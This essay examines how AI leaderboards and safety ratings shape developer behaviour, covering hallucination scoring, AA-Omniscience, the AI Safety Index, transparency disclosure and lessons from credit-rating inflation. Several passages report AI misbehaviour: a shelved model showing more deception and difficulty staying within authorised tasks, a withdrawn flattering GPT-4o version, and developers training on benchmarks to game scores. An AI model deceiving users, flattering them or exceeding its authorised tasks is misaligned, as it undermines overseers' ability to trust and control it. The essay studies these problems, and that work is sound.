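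### Are the voters' favourites less reliable?

In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) tested 17 leading models for hallucination, social bias and harmful content, and found that sycophancy was one of the models' weaknesses. Giskard, which runs the Phare benchmark, reports in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* that the highest-ranking models on LMArena were not necessarily the most resistant to hallucination.

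That finding rules out only a perfect match between popularity and reliability. Popular models could still be more reliable on average. With only 17 models, even a correlation of 0.4 in either direction would be statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (2025) added reasoning models that December, which gives researchers more models to compare.

A better study would compare each model's Phare results with its Arena score before and after the style adjustment for length and tone. If unreliable models dropped in the ranking after the adjustment, this would suggest that voters had been rewarding a confident manner. If they did not drop, voters might be rewarding agreement with the user, or the models might be better in other ways. Arena's newer ranking that accounts for factual accuracy could provide a second comparison.

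### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Benchmarks with known answers reward lucky guesses, though not a flattering tone. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare AI models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. On such an exam, a student who doesn't know the answer should always guess.

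Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. It can decline to answer those 40 or guess on all of them.

| | Declines when unsure | Always guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 64 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 36 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 64% |
| Score if each error costs a point | 60 | 28 |

Guessing raises the model's accuracy score from 60 to 64 but adds 36 false answers. If the scoring subtracts a point for each error, guessing lowers the score from 60 to 28.

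Kalai and colleagues prove that when answers are marked only right or wrong, declining to answer is never the best response, however small the chance of guessing correctly. They examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. On the tenth, WildBench, admitting uncertainty could earn partial credit, but "I don't know" might still score lower than an answer with made-up facts.

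Benchmarks are only one cause of hallucination. Even with error-free training data, a model can't work out an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, from patterns. If 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong after its initial training. Developers could then train it to admit uncertainty, but benchmarks give them a reason not to. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

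Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions and take off t/(1 − t) points for an error. A correct answer still earns one point. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering is worth

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% means a penalty of 9. (For 75%, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

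Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt such penalties. If developers care mostly about ordinary accuracy, a separate hallucination test won't change much, because a model that admits uncertainty would still lose points on the other benchmarks. The proof shows that the scoring rewards guessing, but it doesn't show how much of today's guessing comes from developers' efforts to raise their scores.

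Penalties also suit some tasks better than others. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its own test with a penalty, it argued that models should never make up facts, but that in coding, an attempt that might fail can still be useful. A programmer can often check code by running it, whereas a made-up court case may look just like a real one.

### AA-Omniscience

That test, AA-Omniscience, originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Models answer without search or other tools. They are told they can say they don't know, and that this is better than a wrong answer.

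Another AI model marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the right answer is 24.8, for example, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The net score is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

so it runs from −100 to 100. The test also reports a "hallucination rate":

incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right. In the earlier example, it would be 0% for the model that declines and 100% for the one that guesses. The guessing model's lucky guesses would count as knowledge.

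At launch, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. Claude 4.1 Opus was slightly less accurate but guessed far less, and it came first with a net score of 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that a future version could deduct half a point for an error instead of a full point.

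Artificial Analysis later added the test to its Intelligence Index, which now gives 10% of its weight to accuracy and 5% to not guessing. A single guess then raises the index on average only if it is likely enough to be right. The index penalises a wrong guess more heavily as models learn more, because each error is a larger share of the questions they don't get right. If a model declines whenever it doesn't know the answer, a guess needs a chance of being right above about 56% when the model knows 60% of the answers, and above about 71% when it knows 80%.

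Artificial Analysis's separate Decision Index comes even closer to what Kalai and colleagues proposed. It includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, but the company has added an option to decline to answer.

### Each developer's rate since the test appeared

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis revised the test, removing questions that had become too easy and adding new ones. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* notes that most models score lower on the new version as a result, so the two columns below aren't comparable.

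| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate, original questions | Hallucination rate, revised questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | OpenAI | 81% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 92% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 51% | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | – | 59% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Anthropic | 26% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | – | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 15% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | Google | – | 11% |
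| Grok 4 | xAI | 64% | – |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | 17% | – |

OpenAI's rate of guessing was higher for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5. It then dropped sharply with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so a model can guess less without giving fewer correct answers. But in November the rate was back up at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

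Google's models now have the lowest rates among leading developers. In 2025, Jackson and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as an example of a model that knew a lot but guessed too often. Argon's 15% and 4% come from the same model answering different questions, so the drop isn't further progress.

xAI's rate had fallen by April 2026, when Artificial Analysis listed a version of Grok 4.20 as the model with the lowest rate. Anthropic shows no such fall. Haiku is a small model and Opus a large one, so the table doesn't prove that Anthropic's models have become worse, but Claude 4.1 Opus also had one of the lowest rates in 2025.

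A high hallucination rate can also mean that a model gets most questions right and guesses on the few that remain. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the revised test with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, which implies that it answers about 12 in every 100 questions wrong. Its hallucination rate is about 57%, because those 12 are counted against only the 21 questions it doesn't get right. The published figures for Claude Opus 5.5 imply a lower rate, 50%, but more wrong answers, about 17 in every 100 questions. Carbon gives only four or five wrong answers per 100 questions, though it also gets far fewer right than Fable.

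### Did publishing the rates change behaviour?

The large falls in hallucination rates at Google, OpenAI and xAI all came after Artificial Analysis began publishing the rates, and developers stood to gain from lower ones. Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, reported in a headline that Carbon was the least likely to hallucinate, although Argon's rate was lower. A low rate also raises a model's score on the Intelligence Index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), fewer hallucinations were one of the main reasons for Argon's gains on the index.

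The timing is weak evidence that publishing the rates caused them to fall. OpenAI's rate got worse before it improved, and there is no comparison group of similar developers whose rates were not published. Customers who use AI for legal or medical work want fewer invented facts whether or not a leaderboard measures them. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, had published their argument two months before the test appeared, so some developers were already working on the problem.

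Better instruction-following could also lower the rate. The test includes an instruction to admit ignorance, which most users don't give, so a model might decline to answer in the test but still guess in ordinary conversations. Asking the same questions without that instruction would show how far the improvement carries over.

Developers could also have trained on the test task. They know its instructions and its scoring rule, and Jackson and colleagues released 10% of the original questions. Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, because Artificial Analysis found that 86 models did almost equally well on public and private questions when the revised version launched. But that comparison can't show whether a model was trained to decline this kind of question in general.

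Other developers didn't follow Google partly because the net score gave them little incentive to. On the original questions, Argon got 50% right and GPT-6 Astra 63%, but Astra also gave many more wrong answers, so Artificial Analysis gave them almost the same net score, 42 and 43. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, Astra's 13 extra correct answers were roughly offset by its 12 extra errors. A lawyer who had to find each error before it reached a court might count errors more heavily. With a penalty of three points, Argon would have scored about 28 and Astra about 6.

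The 5% weight in the Intelligence Index is also small enough that gains elsewhere can easily offset a worse rate. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was nine points higher than GPT-6 Astra's, which took less than half a point off its index score, but the score still rose by five points overall. It would have gained about 2.4 points more if it had matched Carbon's 11% without losing accuracy. OpenAI may not have known how to do that, or may have judged that users prefer a model that attempts more questions.

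Google may be making a similar trade-off. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Carbon answered 10 percentage points more questions correctly than Argon, but its hallucination rate rose from 4% to 11%. The amount of reasoning also seems to affect this rate, which was only 4% for Carbon at the medium setting, so a developer can change how often its model guesses without releasing a new one.

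## Do safety ratings draw investment into safety?

Hallucination is only one safety problem, and Artificial Analysis measures it within an index that is mostly about capability. Other organisations rate only safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) aims to offset commercial pressure on AI companies by making their safety practices visible and comparable. This can work only if companies have to make their models or practices safer to get a better grade. If they can improve their grade by publishing documents, they may invest mainly in doing that.

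### What each rating grades

AILuminate grades a model's answers. MLCommons, the consortium behind it, tests chat models on 12 kinds of hazard, using 12,000 private prompts. A group of specialised AI models then picks out the answers that violate its standard. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, grades generally depend on how a model compares with a reference based on two openly available systems. Suppose the reference gives a violating answer to 2% of prompts, or 240 out of 12,000:

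| Grade | Rule | Violating answers in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of answers | Fewer than 12 |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference | 12–119 |
| Good | Half to one and a half times the reference | 120–360 |
| Fair | More than one and a half times the reference | 361–720 |
| Poor | More than three times the reference | More than 720 |

Because the grades are broad, a developer that cut its violating answers from 110 to 20 would still get a Very Good. MLCommons also publishes 12,000 practice prompts, so developers can train their models on the test task. Each test is one prompt and one answer, so the grade doesn't measure how models behave in long conversations or whether agents exceed their instructions.

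The AI Safety Index grades companies, and for its July 2026 edition seven experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment, governance and current harms. Only four of the indicators are sets of safety benchmarks, all in a single domain with nine indicators. The others cover topics such as whistleblowing policies, outside testing and military contracts. The overall grade is the average of the six domains. If the experts weighted the nine indicators equally, the benchmarks would determine about 7% of a company's overall score, and a company whose models improved by a full letter grade on all four would gain only about 0.07 points on a scale that runs to 4.3.

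The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford and other universities, grades AI companies on how much they disclose. It lists 100 pieces of information, such as the size of a company's training data or the results of its risk tests, and gives the company a point for each one it makes public. A company that publishes its test results gets the same point whether they are alarming or reassuring.

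FAR.AI's newer leaderboard comes closest to measuring resistance to misuse. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, it compares four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. FAR.AI launched it in July 2026, Arena's Alignment table followed in October and Artificial Analysis's Safety Index in December, so developers have had little time to respond to any of them.

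### How companies' grades have moved

The AI Safety Index has now appeared four times. Between the last two editions, one company's grade rose, four fell and three stayed the same.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
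| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

Some of these changes in grade are small. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and the Future of Life Institute gives it a C in the table of results but a C+ in the text. The rating method also changed between editions, with one new expert on the panel and two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use. A lower grade therefore doesn't prove that a company became less careful.

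Meta is the company most likely to have responded to a bad grade. It failed in the first edition in 2024, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. By 2026 it had answered the institute's survey and published a more detailed safety framework, a document that sets out how a company will identify and manage severe risks. But it received a D− for current harms, the domain that includes the benchmarks. Approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe also gave Meta another reason to write a better framework.

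xAI went the other way. It had answered the survey before but didn't in 2026, and its grade fell from D to F. Its silence probably explains only part of the drop, since the reviewers also criticised it for Grok's reported mass production of sexual images of minors and for gaps in its risk tests.

Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, so a company gets some credit just for replying. In December 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) welcomed the participation of five leading companies as a win for transparency. The number was still five in 2026, out of nine companies instead of eight. The four that didn't reply all received a D− or an F. Companies with little to report may be less willing to reply, so these grades don't show how much not replying lowered their scores.

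### Better disclosure or safer models?

Of these ratings, the Transparency Index has drawn the clearest response from companies, which was to disclose more. Its average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 on the same 100 indicators. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, which could include information they had never published. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and some set up internal processes to do so.

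In 2025 the average fell 18 points to 40. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a reversal of earlier progress, but it used a largely rewritten test. Only nine of the 100 indicators were unchanged, 55 were new, and several of the others had become stricter. The group of companies also changed, so the fall isn't a good measure of how much less companies disclose. But some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

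The number of companies submitting reports also halved, from 14 in 2024 to seven in 2025, out of 23 that the researchers contacted. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The researchers compiled reports themselves for six companies that hadn't submitted one, including Anthropic and xAI. Those six scored 25 on average, compared with 54 for the seven that took part.

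After seeing their initial scores in 2025, companies corrected, clarified or added to their disclosures on about 19 indicators each, which raised the average score by almost ten points. The rating clearly caused these changes, because companies were replying directly to their scores. But a company can gain ten points this way in a few weeks without changing its model.

Disclosure can still make models safer indirectly. Wan and colleagues report that the index prompted some companies to reveal how they protect their models' weights from theft, and eight of the 13 companies now do. A security team that has to describe its protections may notice what is missing, and outsiders can point out weaknesses. But filling in questionnaires may take staff away from testing models.

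A company's whistleblowing policy can differ widely from its practice. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited Meta with a reasonable policy but marked it down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. They also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba had records inconsistent with their policies.

Better evidence of investment in safety would be a developer improving a model after a poor AILuminate grade, resubmitting it, and then also seeing it do better on an unrelated safety test. Clear public examples are hard to find. The AILuminate results in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) are for models several generations behind those on sale, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Phi 4. Nearly every system did worse on a harder draft test from MLCommons, in which users deliberately try to get around a model's safeguards. But MLCommons identifies those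 models only by number, so a bad result doesn't damage any developer's reputation.

Ratings haven't stopped companies from weakening their promises either. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all softened or dropped commitments to pause development if their models approach certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. Anthropic kept its C+ and its first place in the ratings. The overall score is an average over six domains, so losing a full letter grade in one of them for a weaker safety framework lowers it by only 0.17 points.

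### Why silence should be bad news

An argument from economics suggests that companies should publish their safety results without being pressured. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, sellers who know the quality of their products will all reveal it, because buyers will assume the worst about any who don't.

Suppose five developers have safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Each can prove its score at no cost, and buyers pay more for a model they believe is safer. If all five stay silent, buyers expect the average, 50, so the developers with 90 and 70 gain by publishing. Once they do, buyers expect an average of 30 from the other three, so the developer with 50 publishes too. That leaves an average of 20, so the developer with 30 publishes, and buyers correctly conclude that the last one has a 10. Economists call this unraveling. Unraveling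 also rewards investment, since a developer that raised its score from 30 to 40 could prove it and charge more.

The process can stop early if publishing is expensive. Suppose it costs the equivalent of 25 points. The developers with scores of 90 and then 70 still publish. The developer with 50 would be left with 25 after the cost, which is less than the average of 30 among the remaining three, so it doesn't publish. Buyers then treat all three alike. The developer with a score of 10 could double it without earning more, because buyers wouldn't know.

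For AI developers, the main drawback of publishing risk results may be legal. Wan and colleagues point out that capability results help sell a model, while risk results could increase a company's liability and the likelihood of lawsuits. A company's lawyers may therefore oppose publishing even fairly good risk results.

Unraveling also fails if developers can choose between tests that rank models differently. Suppose there are three safety tests with unrelated rankings. A typical developer has about a 70% chance of finishing in the top third on at least one of them (1 − (2/3)³), and it can publish that result alone. Buyers who see a good score then can't tell whether the model is safe or the developer published only its best result.

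Finally, buyers may not think about missing results. If they assume an unrated model has the average score of 50, developers scoring 50, 30 and 10 have nothing to gain by publishing. College applicants behaved rather like this when they ignored ranks they could have worked out from published data.

A rater can solve part of this problem by grading companies whether or not they cooperate. The Transparency Index gives no point for information it can't find, and the AI Safety Index grades companies even if they ignore its survey. Buyers then see a low grade instead of no grade. But this also lowers the grade of a company that does careful safety work and keeps it private, so the ratings reward publishing as well as safety.

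### How often developers report safety results

Stanford HAI checked whether the developers of seven well-known models had reported results on nine common capability benchmarks and nine common safety and responsibility benchmarks. Developers reported 36 of the 63 possible capability results (57%) and five of the 63 safety and responsibility results (8%). Three of those five were for Claude Opus 4.5, one was for GPT-5.2, and one was for Mistral 3 Large. Under full unraveling, where developers publish their results because people take silence as a sign of a poor score, almost all of the 63 would be public.

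The 8% figure understates how much safety testing developers do, because they also run their own tests and have outsiders try to break their models. Wan and colleagues used a broader measure and still found a large gap. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability tests when they released their models, but only four published risk tests. Only IBM gave outsiders enough detail to repeat its risk tests.

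Most developers don't report results on common safety benchmarks, so buyers have little reason to find it unusual when one company omits them, as they would if it reported no coding results. Large customers could change this by refusing to consider models without a result on a particular safety test. Developers would then have to publish that result or lose sales, even if ordinary users ignored it.

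Reporting more results would help only if the results distinguished between models. On HELM Safety, a collection of five safety tests from Stanford, most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98. A developer whose model scores 0.95 has little to gain from raising its score, and the remaining differences between models may be too small to mean much.

### Safety tests that measure ability

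A published safety score can also reward work on general capability instead of safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues combined several capability benchmarks into a single measure of general ability and calculated how strongly safety benchmark scores correlated with it. For the truthfulness test TruthfulQA and the moral judgement test ETHICS, the correlation across models was about 0.8, so a developer could expect its next model to score better just because it was more capable. On other tests, more capable models tended to score as less safe. The correlation was close to −0.9 for WMDP, which treats knowledge useful for building weapons as unsafe.

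The negative correlation between capability and safety scores isn't a flaw. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may be less safe than GPT-2 precisely because it can help with things like weapon design. A positive correlation doesn't prove that a safety test is useless, either. A model needs knowledge to avoid repeating common misconceptions, and developers with good capability teams may also have good safety teams.

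Still, a test that responds mainly to ability can do harm. Take the earlier two-task example in which capability and safety work compete (g = 0.5) and the developer does 0.13 units of safety work. Suppose buyers start paying 0.2 for each point on a new safety test:

| What the test responds to | Safety effort |
|---|---|
| No test | 0.13 |
| One point per unit of safety work, none for capability work | 0.40 |
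| 0.3 points per unit of safety work, 0.8 per unit of capability work | 0.11 |

The last test reduces safety work, even though a unit of safety work raises the score. It makes capability work so much more rewarding that developers move staff and computing power away from safety. In this model, a new test reduces safety effort whenever a unit of safety work raises the score by less than g times as much as a unit of capability work does. If the two kinds of work help each other, even a poorly designed test increases both.

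Later research suggests that many tests of the same safety property rank models differently. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank models. Benchmarks described as measuring the same capability usually agreed, but those described as measuring the same safety property, such as refusal or bias, often had correlations near or below zero. So the hopeful result from *Pressure Reveals Character*, that models which did well in one category of safety behaviour tended to do well in the others, may not carry over to tests that other people wrote, because it came from a single benchmark.

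*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found similar disagreement among safety tests for agents, using models released in 2024 and 2025. Across 18 models, scores on two of the tests, R-Judge and AgentHarm, were almost uncorrelated (0.02). Models that did better on R-Judge had seemed to do worse on AgentHarm when only seven were compared (a correlation of −0.64), but this apparent trade-off between two kinds of safety came from looking at too few models.

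R-Judge tests whether models can tell if an agent's behaviour is safe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five could tell safe behaviour from unsafe to some extent. A low correlation with ability is therefore not enough to make a safety test good, because a test that measures nothing well can also have a low correlation.

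Some of the study's other results are encouraging. AgentHarm scores agreed fairly well with a separate test of whether models resist attempts to bypass their safeguards (a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models), so the two tests may measure a common quality. After adjusting for general knowledge, the researchers also found no link between any of three safety scores and success on a test of ordinary agent tasks, but with about 20 models they could easily have missed a moderate one.

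Evidence on training is more useful than correlations for deciding what developers should work on. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent research, reports that training aimed at safety made agents much less vulnerable than growth in general capability would have predicted. Developers can't just wait for better models to be safer, but they can make progress by working on safety directly. With a good safety score, they would get credit for that progress.

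For now, an evaluator could publish how strongly scores on each safety test correlate with models' ability, and check whether models given extra safety training score better than otherwise identical copies without it. Tests that passed this check would be better candidates for a leaderboard.

### Laws, lawsuits and customers

Law also influences safety work, and its effects are sometimes easier to see than those of ratings. Google added harmful manipulation to its safety framework after the European Union's code of practice for AI models listed it as a systemic risk. Wan and colleagues treat this as evidence that the code shaped what Google disclosed. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published or updated their frameworks as compliance deadlines approached in Europe and the United States.

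These changes, too, are mostly to documents. The institute's reviewers found that the frameworks often lacked measurable limits, independent audits or anyone with clear authority to stop a release. But unlike a rater, which can only lower a company's grade, a regulator can fine a company that breaks its rules. Governments can also act on a model directly. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security.

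OpenAI and Google face claims that their chatbots contributed to users' suicides, and a jury returned a $375 million verdict against Meta over its failures to keep children safe. The threat of such lawsuits gives developers a strong reason to prevent harm that people can trace to them, but less reason to prevent other harm. It may also make them more reluctant to publish their test results.

Business customers seem to want more information than consumers do. In the Transparency Index, companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high on average as those that sell to both businesses and consumers. IBM, which scored 95, advertises its models as trustworthy enough for business use. This suggests that demanding customers can get companies to disclose more than a public grade would alone. But the business group has only four companies, so the difference could reflect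 the habits of a few managers, and the index measures disclosure rather than investment in safety.

The Future of Life Institute uses rankings from Arena, a capability leaderboard, to help choose which companies to grade on safety. A developer that climbs Arena is therefore more likely to face questions about its safety practices.

### Two costly decisions

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). According to The Wall Street Journal, the problems included more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

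Arena's Alignment table didn't appear until October, and Artificial Analysis's Safety Index didn't appear until December, so the model could not have scored badly on either at the time. OpenAI may have expected bad publicity or complaints from customers. But it had also promised, after withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025, to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. This internal rule, adopted after an embarrassing failure, explains the decision at least as well as any public rating does.

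In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse were better. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

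Such a delay can be expensive, because at the rate Zhang and colleagues found, a typical frontier model loses about a third of its remaining share of revenue in six weeks. Both companies accepted this kind of cost for properties that the main rankings don't score, which suggests that leaderboards and the market behind them don't fully determine how much developers spend on safety.

The decisions are weaker evidence about how much safety work developers do in general, because shelved models make the news but models that companies release despite their staff's doubts may not. A delay also doesn't necessarily improve safety much. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

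Leaderboards may still influence such decisions by changing how much a developer stands to lose by waiting. Anthropic announced its delay when Claude Fable 5.2 had recently led Arena's Coding Index by 107 points, a lead that a rival was unlikely to erase in six weeks. A developer one point behind first place would have more to lose from the same delay, and a developer far behind might worry that investors would lose patience. One company could therefore easily follow an internal safety rule that another would be very tempted to weaken. Several companies' safety frameworks now openly allow for this by making some commitments depend on what competitors do.

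## Who pays the rater, and do grades inflate?

Raters face commercial pressure too. Arena sells services to the laboratories whose models it ranks, and other evaluators take money from developers or rely on them for early access to models. Such ties can lead to rater capture, in which a rater serves the interests of those it rates. This can cause grade inflation, where grades rise without a matching rise in quality. Developers have less reason to improve their models if they can get better grades without doing so.

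### A certifier that tells buyers little

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied a certifier that can see a product's quality, charges sellers a fee and decides how much to tell buyers. He showed that a monopoly certifier may earn the most by revealing almost nothing.

Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If the certifier publishes exact scores, its most profitable fee is 0.25. The top half of sellers pay it, so the certifier earns an average of 0.125 per seller in the market. Now suppose the certifier gives every applicant the same certificate, and buyers assume the worst about any product without one. The certificate raises a seller's price from 0 to 0.5, so every seller will pay almost 0.5 for it. The certifier earns almost four times as much, but buyers learn nothing about quality,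 so a seller that improved its product would get the same price as before.

Camboni and colleagues find something similar for a profit-seeking school with no competitors. When every student is worth hiring, the school sends employers the same signal about all of them, and its fees capture the whole gain. Several business schools do keep grades from employers. But in Lizzeri's model, competing certifiers can end up disclosing everything.

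This theory doesn't describe Arena's public table well, because Arena ranks released models whether or not their developers pay and publishes exact scores. The theory would fit a safety certifier better if developers chose whether to apply and paid for a badge.

### Shopping for the best rating

Published ratings can be too generous even if every rater is honest. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) modelled sellers of financial products who see several ratings and publish the best one.

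Suppose two raters each make an error of 10 points, equally likely to be up or down. As in the earlier example with two copies of a model, the higher of their scores is on average 5 points too high. For a simpler product with errors of only 2 points, the average excess is 1 point. Shopping for the higher rating therefore inflates scores most for products that are hard to assess. Buyers who knew about the shopping could subtract the expected excess, so it misleads only buyers who don't know about it.

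Dave and colleagues built a form of selective reporting into their simulated AI industry. The simulation keeps each developer's best result so far on a benchmark, so the published score can never fall. Under this rule, a model that took the same test 40 times without changing would end up with a score about 2.2 standard errors too high.

### Trusting buyers and the rater's reputation

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) considers raters that may inflate grades on purpose because clients pay them and some buyers take grades at face value.

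Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing, and the rater gives it an A either way. Ten buyers each negotiate their own price. Seven know that the rater always gives an A, so they ignore the grade and pay 50. The other three trust the grade and pay 100. The A brings in an extra 150, and the seller of a worthless product would pay up to that much for it. If no buyers trusted the grade, it would bring in nothing extra, and no seller would pay for it.

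Concern for its reputation may keep the rater honest. Suppose the product has a 30% chance of failing publicly, which would cost the rater 400 in future fees. The expected loss is 120, so an inflated grade is still worth selling for 150. With only two trusting buyers, the rater would earn at most 100 and would refuse. But in a boom, when few products fail, the chance of a public failure might drop to 10%. The expected loss would then be 40, and a single trusting buyer would make inflation profitable.

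Bolton and colleagues likewise predict more grade inflation in economic booms. They also find that competition between raters can make the inflation worse by giving clients more opportunity to shop for a favorable grade. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (*Rating the Raters*, 2009) add that reputation disciplines a rater only if the rater earns enough from sources other than the complex products it is tempted to overrate.

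An inflated AI safety grade may have little chance of being exposed for a long time. A model with weak safeguards might cause no visible harm for years, or the public might never learn which model a criminal used.

Having more buyers who trust ratings doesn't always make the ratings worse, however. Boleslavsky and Shadmehr (2025), in *Signaling with Commitment*, study an analyst who commits to a rating policy in advance and faces consequences, such as legal risk, for giving a bad asset a high rating. Under some conditions, the analyst's best policy becomes more informative as the number of naive investors grows. If people initially expect the asset to be bad, letting the analyst tell sophisticated investors more in private can also help the naive ones. An evaluator that publishes a simple ranking and sells the details may therefore not be harming its public readers.

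### What happened to credit ratings

Investors originally paid for bond ratings. In 1970, Moody's switched to charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds around the time of S&P's switch. While S&P still charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After it started charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

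The rise was concentrated in bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit, as one would expect if money was the reason. A general change in bond quality would have affected both agencies' grades. This is fairly good causal evidence that the source of payment affects grades.

*How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compared industries by how much market share Fitch gained between the mid-1990s and 2006, as it became a serious third competitor to Moody's and S&P. Where Fitch gained more, the older agencies' ratings rose, followed bond yields less closely and became worse at predicting defaults.

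But Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that were changing in other ways. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the question in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* and found no link between Fitch's share and inflated ratings after adjusting for unobserved differences between industries. The evidence that competition caused inflation is therefore much weaker than the evidence on who pays.

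Some of the most damaging ratings were of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which bundle loans or bonds and divide them into slices by risk. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) studied 916 of them. A leading agency often made adjustments outside its own model that enlarged the top-rated slice, and the CDOs with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. Before April 2007, 91.2% of AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's own standard for AA. The study shows that grades had drifted from the meaning the agency published for them, though it doesn't prove that fees were the reason.

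After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made it easier to sue credit rating agencies and gave US regulators more power over them. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that corporate bond ratings then became lower but not more accurate. Agencies gave more false warnings, and investors learned less from their downgrades. Agencies seem to have protected themselves by rating more harshly. A safety rater that feared lawsuits might similarly fail AI models that deserved to pass.

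### Arena's customers and investors

LMArena launched its paid service, AI Evaluations, in September 2025. According to LMArena's *New Product*, customers get detailed evaluations based on users' feedback, samples of that feedback for checking, and agreed delivery dates. Customers include both AI developers and companies that use AI. A press release, *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among the organisations that use LMArena's evaluations to improve their models.

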